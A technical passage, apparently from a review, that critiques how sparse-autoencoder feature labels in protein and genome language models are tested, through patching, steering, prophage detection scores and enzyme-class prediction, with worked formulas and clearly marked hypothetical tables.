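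Nainani and colleagues defined a feature's effect at one position as the change in contact recovery when its activation in the successful run is replaced with its value from the failed run. Because there were about 13 million feature-position pairs, they estimated these effects from gradients instead of running each edit. They then kept only the highest-ranked pairs and replaced all the others with their values from the failed run. To keep 70% of the successful run's recovery, 2,401 pairs (0.022%) were enough for MetXA and 1,801 (0.015%) for TOP2.

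They also searched each layer separately, which gave sets small enough to label by hand. Many of the features in layer 4 fire on short motifs, such as the position two residues before an isoleucine, while many in later layers fire on particular domains. The table shows the results of patching the features they could label.

| Protein and layer | Labelled pairs | Fall in contact recovery | Share of the layer's explainable recovery |
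|---|---|---|---|
| MetXA, layer 4 | 10 of 30 | 0.13 | 35% |
| MetXA, layer 8 | 5 of 11 | 0.07 | 47% |
| MetXA, layer 12 | 8 of 50 | 0.09 | 38% |
| TOP2, layer 4 | 13 of 29 | 0.05 | 19% |
| TOP2, layer 12 | 5 of 18 | 0.16 | 31% |
| TOP2, layer 16 | 6 of 25 | 0.08 | 16% |

For the last column, Nainani and colleagues measured a baseline by patching every feature in a layer, leaving only the SAE's error from the successful run. They counted only recovery above this baseline as explainable. In layer 8 of TOP2, the error alone gave a recovery of 0.59, about the level they required, so they left that layer out. The SAE had failed to capture nearly all of the activity the model needed there.

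They report no comparison with random features. They chose the pairs because their estimated effects were large, so patching them would probably have lowered recovery whatever their labels were. To show that the labelled features matter more than others, they could have patched the same number of unlabelled pairs from the same sets.

The MetXA results also raise doubts about some labels. MetXA has the alpha/beta hydrolase fold. In layer 8, patching the one pair with that label lowered recovery by 0.015, while patching four pairs labelled with other families, such as transketolases, lowered it by 0.059, or about 0.015 each. Nainani and colleagues suggest that the model cross-checks related folds. Or the labels may be too narrow, since these features fire on MetXA, which doesn't belong to the families they name. The labels fit TOP2 better. In layer 12, patching three pairs labelled with its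 own ATPase domain lowered recovery by 0.125, while patching two pairs labelled with other domains lowered it by only 0.008.

In a second experiment, Nainani and colleagues traced connections between features. They patched an early feature, recorded how a later one changed, and then made only that later change in a fresh run. Many domain features depended on motif features. In MetXA, for example, four motif features in layer 4 affected contact recovery through the hydrolase feature in layer 12. This supports their hypothesis that the model uses motifs to recognise domains, although they formed the hypothesis from the same two proteins.

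None of these interventions tests the labels directly, because contact recovery would have fallen by the same amount if "hydrolase" were the wrong label. The labels got a separate test without any intervention. For 23 pairs of a feature and a domain, Nainani and colleagues measured how well the feature separates Swiss-Prot proteins with the domain from others of similar length, and 18 had an AUROC of at least 0.95. This is good evidence of coverage, because a family member on which the feature is silent can at best tie with a protein outside the family:

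$$\text{AUROC} \le R + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-R) \quad\Rightarrow\quad R \ge 2\,\text{AUROC} - 1$$

Here $R$ is the feature's recall when any non-zero activation counts as firing. An AUROC of 0.95 therefore requires a recall of at least 0.90 on the tested proteins. Those proteins may include many close relatives, so recall across the whole family could be lower.

### Steering glycine repeats

Simon and Zou steered three features in the fourth layer of ESM-2 that activate on collagen-like repeats, where every third residue is glycine. Their test sequence was methionine, glycine, two prolines, a masked residue and two more prolines, so the mask was three positions after the glycine. They raised the features' activations only on the glycine, added the SAE's error back, and measured the probability of glycine at every position.

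Steering any one of the three periodic features raised the probability of glycine at the masked position as well as at the edited glycine. In a longer sequence with several masked positions, the effect appeared at every third residue and faded out around the fifth mask. For comparison, Simon and Zou also steered three features that fire on glycine in general and three arbitrary features. The general glycine features raised the probability only at the edited position, and the arbitrary features had a weaker effect at the mask than the periodic ones.

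This experiment comes close to a real test of an explanation. The explanation "fires on glycines in a repeat of three" predicts where the effect should appear, and the general glycine features show that "fires on glycine" would not be enough to predict this. But the test covered only a few short sequences. Simon and Zou plotted only the probability of glycine, so they could have missed other changes. They also set each feature to multiples of its own maximum, so some edits may have been larger than others.

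They tested their own interpretation, not Claude's text. In Claude's summary, one of the three, feature 4616, responds to glycines in "structured regions" and is most sensitive to collagen repeats and GTP-binding motifs. The experiment supports the part about collagen but does not test the part about GTP binding. A follow-up could use the P-loop, a motif found in many GTP-binding proteins, whose two conserved glycines are five positions apart. Steering the feature on the first glycine would show whether it raises the probability of glycine five positions later, three positions later or both.

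### Steering structures and whole sequences

Parsan, Yang and Yang (2025), in *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders*, steered ESMFold, which predicts a protein's structure from ESM-2's internal activity. They chose a feature that correlates strongly with hydrophobicity, the tendency to avoid water, and pushed it in the negative direction while ESMFold processed myoglobin. The predicted protein's surface area exposed to water rose by 31.5%, from 8,370 to 11,009 square ångströms, even though ESMFold still had the correct sequence. The predicted backbone moved by a root-mean-square deviation of 2.76 Å.

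When they pushed the feature the other way, the predicted residues became much more hydrophobic, as the label implies, with the average score on the GRAVY scale rising from −0.36 to 1.53. But the exposed area never fell by more than 0.2%, and at the strongest setting it rose by 16%. Myoglobin is already compact, so there may have been little room for a decrease. Still, the area rose whichever way they pushed the feature, which suggests that strong edits partly just disrupt the structure.

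Four random features, steered with equally large pushes, changed the exposed area by less than 1%. Three of them caused no change to two decimal places, which is surprisingly little for such a large edit, so this control is worth repeating. The experiment supports "hydrophobicity" as a description of how the feature affects predicted residues, at least in this protein. The effect on structure is less specific to that explanation.

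Villegas Garcia and Ansuini (2025), in *Interpreting and Steering Protein Language Models through Sparse Autoencoders*, tried to generate zinc fingers, small domains that fold around a zinc ion. They started from random sequences, raised the activation of features that match zinc-finger annotations, and repeatedly sampled new residues from ESM-2. They then searched 180 of the resulting sequences with a separate annotation tool, which found 24 zinc-finger matches when they had steered two features together, three when they had steered only one, and none with random features or no steering. These counts are strong evidence that the two features together add something specific to zinc fingers, but much weaker evidence that the single feature does.

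Liu and colleagues steered features that ProtSAE's training had already tied to Gene Ontology terms. For seven terms, they masked half of each protein and had ESM-2 fill it in. Steering made the predicted structures more similar to those of natural proteins with the term. However, the researchers left the residues most relevant to the term unmasked, also steered features for its broader parent terms, and reported no comparison with random features. The experiment therefore shows that the edits have a useful effect, but it is unclear how much of it is specific to any one term.

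### An intervention that would test an explanation

Suppose a feature's explanation is "the catalytic loop of tyrosine kinases", and the tester wants to know whether "protein kinases" would be a better description. In most serine/threonine kinases, part of this loop reads histidine, arginine, aspartate, leucine, lysine. Tyrosine kinases usually have alanine or arginine in place of the lysine. The test would go as follows:

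1. Write down the prediction. If the feature represents tyrosine kinases, steering it should make alanine and arginine more likely at this position and lysine less likely, even in a serine/threonine kinase.
2. Choose kinases that the explainer hasn't seen, separated by a homology split, and mask the residue after the leucine.
3. Steer the feature on the aspartate, at several strengths within its normal range.
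4. Repeat with 99 random features and with a related one, such as a general kinase feature. Scale every edit so that $\lVert (f_j' - f_j)\,d_j \rVert$ is the same.
5. Measure how much the predictions change at other masked positions, where the explanation implies no effect.

The table gives invented results for serine/threonine kinases.

| Feature steered | Change for alanine or arginine | Change for lysine | Average absolute change elsewhere |
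|---|---|---|---|
| Tested feature | +0.30 | −0.28 | 0.02 |
| General kinase feature | +0.01 | +0.06 | 0.02 |
| Largest effect among 99 random features | +0.04 | −0.03 | 0.02 |

These results would favour the explanation "tyrosine kinases". If $b$ of $N$ random features have an effect at least as large as the tested one, the chance of such a rank is $(1+b)/(N+1)$, or 0.01 here. The comparison with the related feature shows that not all kinase features have this effect.

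Off-target change matters because a large edit can alter predictions everywhere. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026), an audit of SAE features, divides the intended change by the average absolute change in everything else. A ratio near 1 means the edit changed its target about as much as everything else. In the table, the ratio for the tested feature is $0.30/0.02 = 15$.

Even a clear result from an intervention would show only what the feature adds to the model, not when it fires. Feature sharding can make the two differ, so testing an explanation that covers both requires a coverage test as well as an intervention.

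### What it means if nothing changes

An explanation may be right about when a feature fires even if ablating that feature barely changes the output. *Many Are My Names* gives two reasons why ablation underestimates a feature's role. Several features may carry the same information, and the model may find that information at other positions. Both are likely in proteins. In layer 16 of TOP2, for example, three features that Nainani and colleagues labelled with the same ATPase domain all fire on one valine, so removing one leaves the other two in place.

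Ablating features one at a time can make each look unimportant even when their combined effect is large. Suppose three features each add 2 to the log-odds of the correct residue, which would otherwise be −2. With all three active, the log-odds are 4 and the probability is 0.98. Removing one lowers the probability only to 0.88, but removing all three lowers it to 0.12.

The tester should therefore also ablate groups of features with similar explanations or decoder directions, at every residue where they fire. Masking nearby residues could help, because the model might otherwise predict the right residue from its neighbours. The test also needs at least one edit that changes the output, to show that it can detect an effect. If ablating the group still has no effect, that is evidence against "the model uses this feature to predict the catalytic loop", but not against "the feature fires on the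 catalytic loop".

### A contrast from single-cell models

In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) studied Geneformer and scGPT, which learn from measurements of gene activity in single cells. Of Geneformer's 82,525 features, 52.4% had a significant database annotation, as did 31.0% of scGPT's 24,527. Kendiukhov ablated 50 annotated features in each model. In Geneformer, the median effect on genes that matched the annotation was 2.36 times the effect on other genes. In scGPT, the ratio was 0.98, possibly because the test used placeholder values for gene activity.

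Another test changed the cells instead of the features. Kendiukhov used data from cells in which a laboratory had turned down one gene at a time, including 48 transcription factors with known target genes. Turning down a gene changed at least one Geneformer feature in 92 of 100 cases, but the features that responded matched the known targets for only 3 of the 48 transcription factors. The test may have missed some real matches, because only two or three features responded per gene on average and the list of known targets is incomplete. Even so, an annotation or a successful ablation in such a model would only weakly support an explanation that one gene controls another.

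## Published features put to use by other researchers

Once a group publishes its features, other researchers can test the labels on sequences the group didn't choose. An outside team did this with Evo 2, running one feature on dozens of bacterial genomes. Others have used ESMC's features to predict what enzymes do, but this tests the features rather than their descriptions.

### How an Evo 2 feature got the label "prophage"

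A prophage is DNA that a phage (a virus that infects bacteria) has inserted into a bacterium's genome. Evo 2's developers associated prophages with feature f/19746, from the SAE that Goodfire trained on layer 26 of the model.

No language model wrote this label. The developers started with the concept and looked for a feature to match it, using a targeted search. As an online explainer, *contrastive feature search*, describes it, the search averages each feature's activation over sequences that contain the concept and subtracts the average over sequences that don't:

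$$\Delta_j = \bar f_j^{\,\text{with}} - \bar f_j^{\,\text{without}}$$

The features with the largest differences are the candidates. Subtracting the second average removes features that are active in both sets, such as one for bacterial DNA in general.

The search always returns a feature, because one of the 32,768 must have the largest difference, but that feature may not cover the concept well. Suppose one feature activates at 10 on 30% of prophages, another activates at 2 on all of them, and neither fires anywhere else. Their differences are 3 and 2, so the search selects the first, which misses 70% of prophages. F1 would rank the second feature higher (1 against 0.46), so it is a useful additional check. Goodfire reports using a domain-based F1 to compare many of the SAE's features with biological concepts.

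In the bacterium *E. coli*, f/19746 fires on annotated prophages, including a degraded one. It also fires on CRISPR spacers, short pieces of mostly viral DNA that bacteria store between repeated sequences as a record of past infections. The feature still fired when the developers replaced the spacers with scrambled DNA, which they take as a sign that Evo 2 associates spacers with phages and hasn't just memorised phage sequences. But scrambled spacers contain no viral DNA, so the feature must be responding partly to the repeats around them, and the label "prophages" is slightly too narrow.

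Generalising from one species is also risky, because Evo 2's features can behave very differently in different organisms. CAIRN Institute's *Can a DNA Language Model Tell You Where a Gene Starts?* (2026) trained simple classifiers on the SAE's features for 200-letter pieces of DNA. The classifiers separated promoters (the DNA just before a gene) from the start of the gene itself with an AUROC of 0.889 in thale cress, but 0.500 in mice, which is no better than guessing.

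*Screening of Biosecurity Features in Metagenomic Data with Evo 2 Probes* used the same SAE to look for features that are more active in DNA of biosecurity interest. The researchers used the same data to select and display the features, so they call them candidate associations. A label from a targeted search is similarly tentative until someone tests it on new genomes.

### Testing f/19746 on 80 genomes

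The *LAMBDA* team tested f/19746 on 80 bacterial genomes from 47 species, with 386 prophages whose positions experts had annotated. The feature fired cleanly on the prophages in some genomes, but in others it had a noisy background or fired at scattered places unrelated to prophages.

To score the feature, the team used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which compares yes-or-no predictions with the truth:

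$$\mathrm{MCC} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ and $TN$ count correct "prophage" and "not prophage" predictions, and $FP$ and $FN$ count false alarms and misses. The MCC is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and true labels, coded as zeros and ones. It is 1 for perfect predictions and about 0 for guessing. Predicting "not prophage" everywhere would be right for most of a bacterial genome, but it would not score above 0.

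After some filtering, the feature's average MCC was 0.636, compared with 0.680 for a small neural network that the team had trained to recognise phage DNA from Evo 2's internal activity. The feature did well for a single feature, scoring higher than some purpose-built tools, such as PhiSpy (0.585) and VirSorter2 (0.387), though well below geNomad (0.794). The label describes a large part of what the feature responds to, and not only in *E. coli*.

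The MCC helps much less in deciding how to correct the label. The table shows two hypothetical detectors on a genome of 10,000 windows, 500 of which lie in prophages.

| Detector | Prophage windows found | False alarms | Recall | Precision | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 230 of 500 | 20 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0.64 |
| B | 450 of 500 | 480 | 0.90 | 0.48 | 0.64 |

The label "prophages" would be too broad if f/19746 behaved like detector A, and should then name the kind of prophage the feature detects. It would be too narrow if the feature behaved like detector B, and should then include whatever else activates the feature. The main text of *LAMBDA* gives recall and a false-positive rate for the neural network, but only the average MCC for the feature.

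Averaging over genomes also hides how much the scores vary between them. Forty genomes at 0.95 and forty at 0.32 have about the same average as eighty at 0.636. The team describes clean firing in some genomes and noise in others, so the scores are probably closer to the uneven split. Listing each genome's score, recall and precision would show in which bacteria the label can be trusted.

### Why the feature works only in some genomes

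The team suggests that Evo 2 may have had too little training data from some groups of bacteria, or that f/19746 may be only one of several components that carry the model's prophage signal. The developers' search for the feature might also matter, because it depended on known prophages, and *LAMBDA* notes that phage databases over-represent viruses of common human pathogens. A search based on such data could pick a feature that works best in well-studied bacteria.

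Comparing the feature with the neural network in each genome would help explain the feature's failures. If both fail in the same genomes, Evo 2 may not represent those prophages well. If the network succeeds where the feature fails, Evo 2 contains the information but this feature does not capture it.

A tester could then repeat the targeted search using only the genomes where f/19746 does badly. If a different feature ranks first and fires on most of the prophages in those genomes, the SAE has probably divided prophages between features, as in the absorption and sharding described earlier. "Prophages in some groups of bacteria" would then be a better label for f/19746.

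### The effect of filtering

The score of 0.636 is for the feature combined with a filtering procedure. *LAMBDA* divides each genome into overlapping windows and scores each window. It standardizes the scores within each genome and smooths them along its length. Then it applies a threshold, merges nearby regions and drops short ones.

Filtering raised the neural network's MCC from 0.439 to 0.680. The false-positive rate fell from 12.5% to 1.2%, while recall fell only from 76% to 74%. The MCC gain of 0.24 is more than five times the gap of 0.044 between the network and the feature, so a small difference in how well the filter suits each could account for the gap. The team tuned the filter settings for each model and doesn't describe using a separate set of genomes to do so, so the final scores may be somewhat too high.

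Filtering also changes the claim being tested, because the procedure rescales each genome separately. The score of 0.636 supports the claim that f/19746 is usually more active in prophages than in the rest of the same genome, but not that one fixed activation threshold would find prophages in every genome. Applying such a threshold to the raw activations would probably produce many false alarms in the noisy genomes. The length limit probably also removes isolated short firings, such as those on single CRISPR spacers, so the filtered score can't show that the label fails to cover them.

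The neural network's unfiltered results show how easy negatives can make a detector look more accurate than it is. The network wrongly reported a phage 4.4% of the time on bacterial fragments from which the team had removed known phage sequences, and 12.5% of the time on whole genomes. The team attributes such increases to hard negatives, including degraded remnants of prophages and other mobile DNA that shares genes with prophages.

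### Prophages missing from the annotations

Some apparent false alarms may be correct. The team reviewed 305 regions that at least two models had flagged as prophages but that the annotations didn't include. They judged 22 to be likely phages and 92 to be possible ones. Most of the others had only a weak phage signal or contained other kinds of mobile DNA.

If the 22 likely phages are real, the annotations list at most 386 of 408 prophages, or 95%. A detector that finds the missing ones has a higher true precision than the benchmark measures, so the team calls its MCC scores conservative.

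However, the review could only find prophages that at least two models had already flagged. The annotations would still lack any prophages that every model missed, and including those would lower recall, so it is hard to know whether complete annotations would raise or lower the feature's 0.636. Knowing which of the 305 regions activate f/19746 would help in judging the label. If the feature often fires on the other mobile DNA, that would suggest "mobile genetic elements" is a better description than "prophages".

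### The descriptions that came with ESMC

Biohub released ESMC on 27 May 2026, together with the ESM Atlas, a searchable map of 6.8 billion proteins. The release accompanies *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, a preprint by Candido, Hayes and colleagues. Agents wrote descriptions for one of the published SAEs, which has 16,384 features and takes its input from layer 60 of the largest model (Biohub, 2026).

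*ESMC SAE Features* states that the GPT-5 agents mentioned earlier based their descriptions on each feature's activations in Swiss-Prot. It also warns that the descriptions are "not necessarily comprehensive", especially for features with a complex meaning or few Swiss-Prot activations.

This page and Biohub's code repository, model overview and announcement give no accuracy figures for the descriptions. The agents' checks on held-out data must have produced scores. Publishing these for each feature would let users judge which descriptions to trust, although the agents' revisions could have inflated the scores.

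The table does provide a threshold for most features, above which users can rely on the description. Unfortunately, it doesn't state which scale the threshold uses. Feature 0, which responds to the Nudix box, has a threshold of 0.38 and a maximum activation of 13.8. If 0.38 is an ordinary activation, it is only 3% of the maximum. But Biohub also provides a normalised activation,

$$\tilde f_j = \frac{f_j}{\max f_j}\,\ln\frac{N}{n_j}$$

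where $N$ is the number of proteins in UniRef90 and $n_j$ is the number on which feature $j$ is active. On this scale, a threshold of 0.38 corresponds to 10% of the maximum. For feature 9, which responds to collagen repeats and several other patterns, the two readings give 4% and 26%. A coverage test could give quite different results depending on which one the tester chose.

Feature 12 in the table is an example of limited activation in Swiss-Prot. Its description is about long, disordered regions at the ends of proteins. In UniRef90, its five strongest activations are all above 23. In the version of Swiss-Prot that Biohub filtered to remove close relatives, the two strongest are above 20, but the fourth is only 8.5. The agents may therefore have had very few examples of what activates this feature most strongly.

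### A quick check for over-broad descriptions

Researchers can use the published frequencies to check a feature's description without computing new activations. A feature can't fire on more members of a class than it fires on proteins in total, so its recall can't exceed the number of proteins it fires on divided by the size of the class that the description names.

Feature 14's summary in *ESMC SAE Features* describes "a protein's principal functional region", often near one end of the protein. The region can be the core of a folded domain or a short interaction motif in a disordered region. A great many proteins have a region that fits this description, but the feature is active on only 7.7 million of the 208 million proteins in UniRef90, or 3.7%. If one protein in five fits the summary, feature recall can't exceed $0.037/0.20 \approx 0.19$. The 3.7% includes every non-zero activation,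 so a higher threshold would lower this bound further.

The check can only reject descriptions, because a feature that fires on exactly as many proteins as the named class contains could still be firing on the wrong proteins. But it is easy enough to run on every description that translates into a database query, and it would show which descriptions to examine first with the full coverage procedure.

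### Predicting enzyme classes from the features

Hu and colleagues published one of the first outside uses of these features in June 2026. They used the features to predict Enzyme Commission (EC) numbers, which classify enzymes by the reaction they catalyse. The first part of the number gives one of seven main classes, such as hydrolases, which use water to break bonds. The first three parts together give a much narrower subclass.

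They took 4,868 bacterial and archaeal enzymes from Swiss-Prot, covering 161 of these subclasses. For each protein, they marked the 64 features with the highest average activation as present. They then trained logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on 80% of the proteins and tested it on the rest. For comparison, they ran BLASTp, which finds the most similar training protein, and a classifier that counts three-letter pieces of the sequence.

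| Method | Correct first guess | Correct class in first five |
|---|---|---|
| Three-letter pieces | 57.3% | 68.8% |
| BLASTp | 80.5% | 82.7% |
| ESMC features, present or absent | 78.9% | 88.5% |
| ESMC features with activation strengths added | 85.6% | 90.5% |

The features contain a lot of information about enzymes. Some of the accuracy probably comes from recognising related proteins, because the random split within each subclass doesn't separate homologous proteins. BLASTp found a match in the training set for 87.4% of the test proteins. For the 123 proteins without a match, the top five predictions from the present-or-absent features still included the correct subclass 62.1% of the time.

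In a harder test, Hu and colleagues left one enzyme subclass out of training at a time and predicted the main class of its members. Predictions from the features were correct in 47.7% of cases, compared with 26.6% for predictions from three-letter pieces. This is better evidence that the features capture something more general than close similarity, although enzymes in different subclasses can still be related.

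### Why the accuracy doesn't test the descriptions

The classifier never uses the descriptions. Its score for enzyme class $c$ is

$$s_c = \beta_c + \sum_j w_{cj}\, b_j$$

where $b_j$ is 1 if feature $j$ is among the protein's top 64 and 0 otherwise, and $\beta_c$ and $w_{cj}$ are numbers fitted to the training data. If someone shuffled all 16,384 descriptions, so that a feature for hydrolases had a description about collagen, the accuracy would still be 78.9%.

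Hu and colleagues then look up the most informative features for each main class and treat their descriptions as reasons for the prediction. The top feature for hydrolases, F10236, is described in terms of the geometry of the catalytic site in enzymes with the alpha/beta hydrolase fold. They suggest that such features turn a prediction into a testable hypothesis, for example that a protein is a hydrolase because its activations match this catalytic machinery.

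That is a reasonable way to generate ideas for experiments, but it assumes the description is right. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-5's text may contain errors or oversimplifications. They also use a feature's rank, rather than Biohub's threshold, to decide whether it is present, so some descriptions may not apply at the activation levels they use.

An accurate description of when a feature fires may not explain a classifier's prediction, because a linear classifier can use any feature that is more common in one class than in others. For example, the top feature for translocases, which move substances across membranes, is described as firing on bundles of helices that span the membrane. Such helices are a good clue to the class because translocases work in membranes, but many other membrane proteins also have them.

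A similar doubt applies to F10236. Averaging tends to drop features that fire on only a few residues, so F10236 may respond to more of the hydrolase domain than its description suggests. In a webinar announcement, *ESMC Interpretability and the ESM Atlas*, Biohub also promises to show users the features "responsible for a protein's function". Without an intervention on those features, the evidence supports only an association with that function.

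A test of the descriptions would have to use their text. A language model could try to predict a protein's enzyme class from the descriptions of its active features, without the protein's name or sequence. Descriptions of other features would again serve as the control. A description that is too broad could still do well, because "hydrolases" gives the right class even if the feature fires on only one family of hydrolases.

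### Why the most informative features share so little with enzyme class

To rank the features, Hu and colleagues used mutual information, which measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \sum_{x,y} p(x,y)\ln\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,p(y)} = H(Y) - H(Y \mid X)$$

Here $X$ is whether the feature is present, $Y$ is the enzyme class, and the entropy $H(Y)$ is the uncertainty about the class before checking the feature. Their software uses natural logarithms, so the results are in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

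The highest value they report is 0.066 nats, for the translocase feature, while F10236 has 0.025. The entropy of the seven main classes in their benchmark is about 1.87 nats, so even the best feature removes only about 3.5% of the uncertainty about the class. They list the best features for each class separately, so they may instead have compared each class with all the others combined. In that case, a feature could score at most 0.31 nats for translocases, and 0.066 would be about 21% of that maximum.

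These low values don't mean the descriptions are wrong. The next table shows three invented features in the same benchmark, which contains 1,100 hydrolases and 3,768 other enzymes. Mutual information is calculated between each feature and whether the enzyme is a hydrolase.

| What the feature detects | Hydrolases | Other enzymes | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| One family of hydrolases, perfectly | 80 of 1,100 | 0 of 3,768 | 0.025 |
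| Something slightly more common in hydrolases | 550 of 1,100 | 942 of 3,768 | 0.024 |
| All hydrolases, perfectly | 1,100 of 1,100 | 0 of 3,768 | 0.53 |

The first feature scores low because it is absent from most hydrolases, so its absence gives little information about the class. A description that named the family would be completely correct. The second feature scores nearly the same, although most of the enzymes it fires on aren't hydrolases, so mutual information can't distinguish a narrow, accurate detector from a broad, unreliable one.

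This also explains how the classifier can do so well when no single feature is very informative. Each protein has 64 features marked as present, and these can differ between hydrolase families, so a classifier can combine many features that each detect one family. "Hydrolases" would be too broad an explanation for any one of these features, even though together they identify hydrolases well.

F10236's score of 0.025 is consistent with a feature that detects one family perfectly, but also with many other patterns. Its description names the alpha/beta hydrolase fold, which is narrower than "hydrolases" but still covers many families. Counting how many of these families activate the feature would show whether the description is still too broad.
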